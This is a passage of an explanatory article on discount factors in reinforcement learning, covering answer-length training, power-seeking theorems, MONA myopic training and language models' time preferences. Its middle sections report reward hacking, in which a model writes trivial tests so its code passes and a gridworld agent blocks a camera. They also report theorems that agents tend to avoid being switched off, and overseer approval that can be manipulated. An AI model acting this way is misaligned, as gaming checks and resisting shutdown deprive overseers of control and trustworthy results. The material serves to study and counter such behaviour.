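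Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B trained and took their tests on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, with three training seeds and ten evaluation seeds for each result. Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 trained on a different set of problems and then took four other tests, with five evaluation seeds. Shorter answers give a model less text to learn from, so where necessary the researchers adjusted the number of answers per question to keep the totals comparable. Some of the results were as follows:

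| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
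| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Discounting shortened Phi-4's answers by a third or more on every test. The model's accuracy rose on three of them and fell by 1.2 points on the Olympiad problems. Qwen2.5 14B also did slightly worse on the Olympiad problems (35.1 to 34.8 per cent) and improved or stayed the same on the rest. The large gains call for some caution, since the AIME has only 30 problems and Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers. The finding that answers get shorter at about the same accuracy is much better supported, because it holds for all four models.

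The way the researchers chose γ limits what a designer can learn from this result. They tried several values, kept those whose accuracy on the training problems was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest answers. This method is sensible, and they tested on problems outside the training set, but they had to find an adequate γ by trial. They recommend lowering γ until training accuracy starts to slip, but do not report the values this rule led to. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the three-policy example would suggest.

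### A discount factor for each reward

Discounting had worse effects in an earlier study from February 2025. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce long chains of thought, in which a model tries several approaches, checks its work and goes back when it finds a mistake. They used PPO with two kinds of reward. One came at the end and depended mainly on whether the answer was correct. They added the other, a penalty on repeated text, because the model had started repeating itself to lengthen its answers when it couldn't solve a problem.

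They gave each reward its own discount factor. A penalty for repetition should fall on the repeated tokens themselves, which calls for a lower γ. A correct answer may depend on a step that the model took thousands of tokens earlier, which calls for a higher one. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, support this:

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
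|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% |

The model scored 50.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, so training with γ = 0.99 for both rewards made it worse. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 3.5 to 0.2 per cent.

The heavier discount on correctness also changed how the model reasoned. It switched approaches more often, which Yeo and colleagues measured by counting the word "alternatively", and it quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. They hypothesize that training undervalued the intermediate steps because only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, but they didn't test this separately. The arithmetic is consistent with their explanation, since at γ = 0.99 a token 1,000 places before the end gets 0.00004 of the reward.

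Discounting may have helped in one study and hurt in the other partly because the studies assigned credit differently. Ayoub and colleagues used the correct policy gradient, which multiplies the reward for a K-token answer by γ^K and gives every token the same credit. Yeo and colleagues used the shortened update, which multiplies the reward by γ^(K−t) for the token at step t, so tokens far from the end received much less credit than late ones. Both methods put pressure on the length of the whole answer, but the second also makes the early reasoning count for less. The studies also differed in models, algorithms and answer lengths, so credit assignment can't be the whole explanation.

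### Discount settings in practice

Both studies treat γ = 1 as the normal setting for correctness, which is safe because every answer ends. Ayoub and colleagues compare their method with undiscounted training, and Yeo and colleagues keep γ = 1 for correctness except in experiments that vary the discount factor.

Training without a discount can make answers too long. When Yeo and colleagues used γ = 1 and a plain reward for correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B both kept lengthening their answers until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. A reward that depended on answer length made training more stable. Designers can thus control length through γ, the reward or a hard limit. Ayoub and colleagues point out that a small penalty per token works much like discounting when the reward depends only on success or failure.

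These experiments used models of up to about 14 billion parameters on self-contained questions, so they don't establish what the leading laboratories do in 2026, especially for agents that work on a task for hours. On such tasks, a per-token discount factor must be extremely close to 1 for early tokens to keep much credit. If an agent produces a million tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, the first token keeps half its credit only if γ is about 0.9999993. At γ = 0.9999, a high value in most other applications, the first token keeps practically none. A designer could instead count each tool use as one step. With γ = 0.999, the first of 500 such steps would keep 61 per cent of its credit.

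### A lower discount factor as protection against errors

The reasons given so far for a high γ assume that the agent can find the best policy for the γ it uses. An agent with little data often can't, and a lower γ may then give better results, even when those results are evaluated with the higher γ.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor a designer uses to evaluate an agent from the one the agent uses to plan. The agent estimates from data how the environment responds to its actions, then picks the best policy for that estimate. With a high planning γ, the agent can overfit, choosing a policy that looks good only because of small errors in the estimate.

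To explain the effect, they fix the rewards and count how many policies could be optimal in some environment. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. No policy leaves the set as γ rises, because a policy that is best in some environment at a low γ is also best at a higher γ in a slowed-down version of that environment, where the state sometimes doesn't change. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1 (provided that the highest reward isn't available in every state). A lower γ therefore gives the agent fewer ways to fit the noise in its data.

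Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γₑ is the discount factor for judging the agent and γ is the one for planning, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

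The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing γ. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each action, γ = γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is more than 8,000, although no policy could lose more than 100. The simulations are more informative. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the agent's performance improved, then worsened, as the planning γ rose towards 0.99, and the best γ was higher when the agent had more data.

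Many agents learn values directly, without a model of the environment. One common method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimated value V(s) of a state towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower γ has the same effect here as a penalty on large value estimates. The step comes from multiplying the update by γₑ/γ:

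(γₑ/γ) × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

The first three terms on the right are an ordinary update with the higher discount factor γₑ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero. If γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards are 1.1 times as large and the last term is a tenth of the current estimate. This kind of penalty, called regularisation, is a standard way to prevent overfitting in machine learning.

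In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another. Lowering γ pulls value estimates towards zero, but this pull is weak for rarely visited states, so uneven coverage reduces the benefit. They then trained simulated robots on up to 200,000 steps of experience and scored them without discounting. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience.

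An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters can also give this protection. In the grid worlds, it worked about as well as lowering γ. On the simulated robots, it sometimes did better and sometimes worse. A designer who wants the agent to give weight to distant rewards can therefore try such a penalty first and keep γ high.

The argument from errors in a learned model is also weaker for a language model that answers a single question. Its next state is the text so far plus the token it has chosen, so there is nothing about the environment to estimate. An agent that runs programs or searches the web, however, has to learn how its environment responds.

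## Does training an agent to be short-sighted make it safer?

A low discount factor can protect an agent from errors in its own model of the world. But some AI safety researchers are interested in short-sighted agents because an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to arrange the future in its favour.

Suppose the household robot gets part of its reward from a sensor that measures the condition of the house. If the robot spends one step bending the sensor, it loses the reward of 1 that it would have earned by cleaning, but receives an extra 0.5 at every later step. The discounted gain is 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the lost reward only when γ is above 2/3, so a robot with γ = 0.6 would leave the sensor alone.

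Bending the sensor is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Lowering γ makes this kind of hack less attractive, but how low it must go depends on the size of the gain. If the bent sensor added 10 per step, bending it would pay at any γ above 1/11. Only at γ = 0 does the robot have no reason to do it however large the later gain is. (The discount factors just below 1 that shorten a language model's reasoning are far too high for this purpose.)

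### Patience and open options

Many theorists have argued that agents with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still counts among the most recent and detailed results of its kind. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

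power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best possible return from s − reward in s]

Subtracting the reward in s leaves out what the agent gets just for being there, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the rest into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

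To see how γ affects the choice, imagine that the robot is standing in a hall. It can switch itself off for good, or it can walk through a corridor to one of several rooms and stay there for ever. Being off, the corridor and each room all have independent random rewards of this kind. With n rooms, the probability that switching off is the best choice is

1/2 − γ × (n/(n + 1) − 1/2)

| γ | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
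|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 25% | 1% |

At γ = 0, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, so the number of rooms makes no difference. Turner and colleagues observe the same in a similar example. As γ approaches 1, the robot goes wherever the permanent reward is highest, and being off is only one of 4 or 100 possibilities. A longer corridor can also make the robot more likely to switch itself off. With γ = 0.9 and 99 rooms, it would do so 33 per cent of the time if the corridor took ten steps, with a random reward at each, compared with 6 per cent if it took one.

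The theorems apply to any reward function and cover every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so the rewards don't need to be random. A choice is optimal for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. Some results hold for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the part of the environment with more options contains an exact copy of the other part. Turner and colleagues describe this condition as hard to satisfy. It fails in the hall, because switching off takes one step and reaching a room takes two.

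The most widely applicable results cover agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. The average depends only on where the agent ends up. An agent that is switched off stays off, but there are usually many other places it could end up, so such agents tend to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

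The theorems therefore support the worry about very patient agents, but they don't show that impatient ones are safe. Where the exact symmetry holds, the tendency to keep options open exists at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorems also assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can fully observe them, and that its policy is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the last assumption and extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Counting every shuffle equally is harder to defend as a forecast, because designers try to choose a good reward function rather than a random one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

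### Myopic optimisation with approval from an overseer

A household robot with γ = 0 won't tamper with its sensor for later gain, but it won't repair the house either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the first property without the second. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. The agent trains only on the reward for its present action, but part of that reward is approval from an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help later. The two training objectives are

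Ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards, possibly discounted

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose the overseer of a robot in a worn house knows the values calculated earlier for γ = 0.9, and sets the approval for each action at 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to. Repairing then earns 4.31 and cleaning 4.08, so the robot repairs the house, even though it considers only its next reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval reflects the true value of the next state under the best policy. If the approval reflects the value under an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

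MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning when the agent could gain from a plan that the overseer would not expect to be useful. Bending the sensor still raises the robot's later rewards, but training no longer gives the robot credit for them. This works as long as the overseer sees no benefit in what the robot is doing when it approaches the sensor, even if they don't notice that the sensor is bent.

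This protects against multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. A single action that earns an undeserved high reward is still a problem.

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Under a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path in the graph runs from the agent's decision, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision affects every later state, and each later state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all these states and rewards. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the objective for a given decision, and no path leads to them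 through a later state, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval at the present step.

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions are built into the diagram, which has no arrow from later events to the approval. Even under these assumptions, the agent has an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

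### The test-writing and camera experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

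Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with both methods on the same rewards, using ten random seeds per method. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also counted towards the earlier test-writing step. Under MONA, only a step's own reward counted towards it, and the score for the tests served as approval.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a sorted list, it wrote a test that used a list already in order and a program that returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. The ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

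Two features of the setup probably made hacking more likely. The first was a length penalty, which Farquhar and colleagues think strengthened the effect. Returning the list unsorted saved eight characters, which reduced the penalty by 0.016. The second was that they told the model it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve. They believe this subtly affected what the model learned.

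The second experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, after which the camera detects the box and the episode ends. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. This earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, while the intended behaviour earns at most 1.

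Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by computing the best policy for a corrected reward, which subtracted a point for the second box. They used the value of each state under that policy as the overseer's approval. They mostly used value iteration, which calculates the policy directly, but also trained neural networks with PPO and averaged the results over ten trials. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the PPO data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent. MONA led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time.

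The MONA experiments with value iteration also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Hacking became more common as this horizon grew. When random noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. In another test, MONA training started from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack, so MONA must do more than keep the agent from discovering it.

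In another experiment, a language model made decisions under a monitor, and ordinary training again led to multi-step reward hacking while MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues also tested agents bidding in auctions, where they expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents learned the same honest bidding under both methods, so the test was inconclusive about whether MONA helps.

The experiments show that MONA can work where the designers know what the hack is and have made it available. The camera experiment especially favours the method because its overseer starts with a perfect description of the intended behaviour. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that take hundreds of actions.

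### Why the overseer must not wait for the outcome

If the overseer always ran the task to its end before approving an action, and based the approval on the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer of the camera agent, for example, would approve pushing a box in front of the camera because of the two points that came later, and the agent would again have a reason to do it.

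A less obvious version of the problem appeared in one of the language-model tasks. For each first step, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval for that step. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions because the frozen copy made them, but it learned to exploit the copy, and the hacking returned.

They rank several ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task alone. This is restrictive, since the agent can't follow a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Delegating the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more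 ambitious plans but adds the risk that traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid up its price. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding why the price was high.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

In the test-writing task, the agent could cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this. Flattering a user is also a single-step reward hack, because a chatbot can do it within one response. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a designer treated a month of autonomous work as one step, MONA would not prevent any hack completed within that month.

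MONA can also prevent an agent from learning useful strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Rejecting such a move would be a loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling move that scores well could be a good new strategy or a way of exploiting the error. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the possible harm from existing systems too limited to justify giving up useful strategies. They recommended better monitoring for those systems and saw MONA as a method for much more capable ones.

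A designer can compromise by counting only the rewards from the next M steps. Unlike a low discount factor, this gives rewards beyond the cutoff no direct weight, however large they are. They may still affect the agent indirectly, because training also shapes its decisions at later steps within the window. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

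Heath tried to replace the ideal overseer in the camera task with a learned one. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the overseer's approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

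This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent mostly failed at the task, having trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence that hacking requires. Heath attributes the result to too little training. His overseer also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because nobody has to recognise the hack. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deceptive agents, but how to build a good overseer remains an open question.

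### Short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour

The case for myopic training assumes that an agent trained only on immediate rewards will behave as if only immediate rewards mattered. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail even in a very simple game. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and on what it did one step earlier:

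| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next reward by 1, so cooperation is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method and γ = 0 almost always defected.

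Adding population-based training, a common technique for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, changed the result. It trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher rewards because they had also cooperated at the previous step, so selection kept copying them. This happened even when selection used the reward from only one step.

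Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed to produce short-sighted behaviour, even without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action but couldn't observe what that action had been. Its experience therefore consisted mostly of cooperating twice in a row, for a reward of 0, or defecting twice in a row, for −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was for an agent that should care only about the present step.

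Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. In most settings, this lowered cooperation to near its level without selection, but it remained as high as 20 per cent with ten agents and selection at every step.

They then simulated a news recommender that was trained only to predict the next click. In the simulation, showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service more if they like what they see and less if they don't. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers also changed faster and their interests changed more. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Moving the recommenders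 between groups of readers didn't solve the problem in this simulation. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so it shows how selection can amplify them but not how large they are on a real service.

The same risk applies to MONA. In the test-writing task, the hacking agent had the higher training score. A developer who trained several models with MONA and released the one with the highest total reward would be selecting for any multi-step hacks that had appeared by chance. Myopic training keeps its benefit only if the developer also avoids using outcome rewards to choose between models.

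A language model may also have learned to pursue longer-term goals before myopic training begins. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage. MONA removes one source of such behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the model won't show it.

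### Patient successors and slow harms

A short-sighted agent could also build a patient one. If an agent with γ = 0.6 counts its successor's rewards as its own, it should want the successor to use γ = 0.6 as well, because exponential discounting is time-consistent. But an agent with γ = 0 doesn't care what its successor does after the present step, so it will build whatever earns the most reward now. If a householder rewards the robot on delivery for a control program that will keep the house in good condition for twenty years, the robot's best choice is to deliver a patient program. That program may then have a strong incentive to bend the sensor. Under MONA, the overseer could refuse to approve the design, but they would have to judge the successor's future behaviour from a single step of the robot's work.

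Myopia also removes an agent's reasons to prevent slow harms, since at γ = 0 the agent places no value on a repair that only prevents later damage. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them, and may still change them as a side effect.

MONA relies on the overseer to make up for this. If the overseer knows that damp in the walls will eventually ruin the house, they can approve of early repairs. But if nobody foresees the damage, a robot trained with MONA never learns that skipping repairs leads to it. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a high γ could learn this from experience, because the damage would eventually reduce its reward.

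## Do language models discount the future when they choose?

Designers set a discount factor when they train an agent, but no one sets one for the decisions a language model makes in use. A model might advise a householder to repair the roof now or wait a year, or decide how much of a budget to spend early in a project. The discount factor used in its training, γ, applies over the tokens of an answer, so we can't infer from it how the model weighs a sum next month against a sum today. To find out, researchers have asked language models the kind of questions that psychologists ask people.

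### How researchers fit k

Each question offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Researchers usually assume the hyperbolic curve, which gives a sum delayed by t days a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and look for the k that best fits the answers. A sum of 100 due in 30 days is worth about 72 today at k = 0.013 and about 92 at k = 0.003.

One answer only puts k on one side of a threshold. The two sums are equally attractive when

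k = (later sum / sooner sum − 1) / t

Someone who takes $50 today over $60 in 100 days has a k above 0.002. If they would wait the same 100 days for $80, their k is below 0.006, and further questions narrow the range.

One standard set of 27 questions comes from a 1999 study by Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel. They tried values of k between the questions' thresholds and kept the one that matched the most answers. The best k was about 0.013 for people who didn't use drugs and about 0.025 for heroin users in treatment, and it matched more than 90 per cent of the answers in both groups.

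### Patient on one test, impatient on another

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the 27 questions to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They told each model that it was a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances, and asked it to answer "now" or "later". They also report results for a Gemini and a Claude model:

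| Group | Fitted k per day | Present value of 100 due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 95 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 95 |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 95 |
| People who didn't use drugs | 0.013 | 72 |
| Heroin users in treatment | 0.025 | 57 |

By this measure, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people, but still steeply compared with bank interest rates. At k = 0.0016, a sum due in a year has to be 58 per cent larger than a sum today to be equally attractive, and nearly six times as large at the human value of 0.013. Three models share the same k, probably because the scoring method can return only a limited number of values.

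A second test of the two Qwen models gave very different results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the sooner sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner sum, at which the model changed its answer. Each switch gives a value of k. The median was 0.018 for the 4B model and 0.057 for the 8B model, which now made both look less patient than people. The 4B model's values averaged 0.076 and went as high as 0.657, so no single k describes its answers well.

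The 8B result uses only 8 of the 27 questions, because the search found no switch on the others. The researchers interpret a missing switch as a refusal to wait for any amount, but a model that always waits would also have no switch. In one case, the 8B model chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The paper's main finding, that language models discount far less steeply than people, therefore depends on using the original questionnaire.

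Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. When the 4B model could write up to 200 tokens before answering, it switched on 10 questions instead of 26, because it usually took the money now whatever the later sum was. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and when the later sum was $85 it gave inflation as a reason not to wait. The 8B model switched on 12 questions instead of 8, and its written reasoning compared the two options more carefully.

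The 8B model showed its most striking patience when a different prompt told it to play a heroin user in treatment. With reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that delaying gratification might help its recovery. The real heroin users in the 1999 study were less patient than other people, so the model seems to have followed a familiar story about recovery. When it played the ordinary adult, reasoning barely changed its average k (0.084 without and 0.086 with).

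The written reasoning didn't always match the answer either. When the 4B model played the heroin user, its reasoning favored taking $47 today over waiting 160 days for either $924 or $925. It chose the $47 over the $924 but chose to wait for the $925.

### Investments that can't pay out in time

Picking an investment that pays out after the money is needed is a mistake, while an impatient choice isn't necessarily one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time, from one month to 50 years. The researchers also varied the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation, which made 960 prompts per model.

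If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The researchers call a model coherent to the extent that it chooses the $20,000 in these cases. The next table gives the percentage of answers in which four of the models chose the ten-year investment:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
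| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4B model that always answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the investment that couldn't pay out by the deadline about half the time. With a two-year deadline, this split came from the order of the options rather than indecision. The model always picked whichever option came first, so reversing the order changed its answer in every pair of prompts. The size of the later sum made almost no difference.

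Several frontier models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 reached 95 to 100 per cent coherence. The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year investment until the deadline reached ten years, when they began to choose it almost always. The researchers suspect that these models relied on a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", but correct reasoning would produce the same jump, since the larger sum arrives at ten years. Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 also became sensitive to the order of the options at 20 and 50 years, while Opus 4.7 did not, and this is better evidence for a crude rule. An experiment that also varied the payout dates could settle the question.

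The order of the options also affected the results when there was no deadline. Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment every time when that option came second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it came first. Its overall rate of 62 per cent looks like a mild preference for waiting only because it averages the two orders. Opus 4.7 and the Qwen models in the table preferred the ten-year investment in either order.

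The prompts without a deadline also let us check whether k predicts a model's other choices, and for Qwen3-4B it did not. At the model's questionnaire value of 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. It chose the $100,000 in 97 per cent of cases, which would fit only a k below about 0.0015. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the test extends the hyperbola from delays of weeks and months to ten years, and the prompts describe an investment rather than a gift of cash.

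### Finding and steering the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce these choices. The model has 36 layers, and each passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers copied activations from the run on one prompt into the run on another and checked whether the choice changed. One pair of prompts differed only in a sentence that set an eight-month deadline. The model chose $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying activations from the run with the deadline into the run without it had little effect at layer 20 but almost fully restored the short-term choice by layer 24.

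Across several such methods, the main effects appeared in layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier using the activations at layer 26 distinguished text expressing a short-term choice from text expressing a long-term one with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The activations kept deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries, even though the deadline often didn't affect the model's answer. Another classifier could use the same region to detect errors in a chain of mathematical reasoning with about 95 per cent accuracy, so the region isn't devoted to time alone.

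The researchers used 300 pairs of long-term and immediate choices, and subtracted the model's average activations for the immediate choices from those for the long-term ones. To steer the model toward long-term choices, they added a multiple of this difference to its activations while it was running. To steer it toward immediate choices, they subtracted it. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to long-term and immediate answers on 20 prompts. At the best setting, the ratio between the two, averaged per token, rose by a factor of about 3.4.

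Steering also changed what the model wrote. Asked what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, the model gave advice about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about deadlines and immediate communication when steered towards the short term. Another language model scored the responses on a scale from −10 to 10, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human ratings. Over 13 such prompts, the average score shifted by at most 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term.

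Steering at only 1.2 times the largest setting in the main tests made the text incoherent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, whereas the classifier detected the preference most accurately at layer 26. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. Neither of their measures shows whether steering gives the model a different k or stops it choosing investments that pay too late. A model that gives more weight to the long term in every choice might even do worse when a deadline requires the short-term option.

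### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have asked models different questions and reached different conclusions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, then drew a discount curve from these sums. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely and an exponential did not. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

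The paper concludes that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but this doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. A hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays, but it can still be steep. At the human k of 0.013, $1,000 due in 60 months is worth about $40 today. Patience depends on the fitted k, which can differ greatly between two models with hyperbolic curves.

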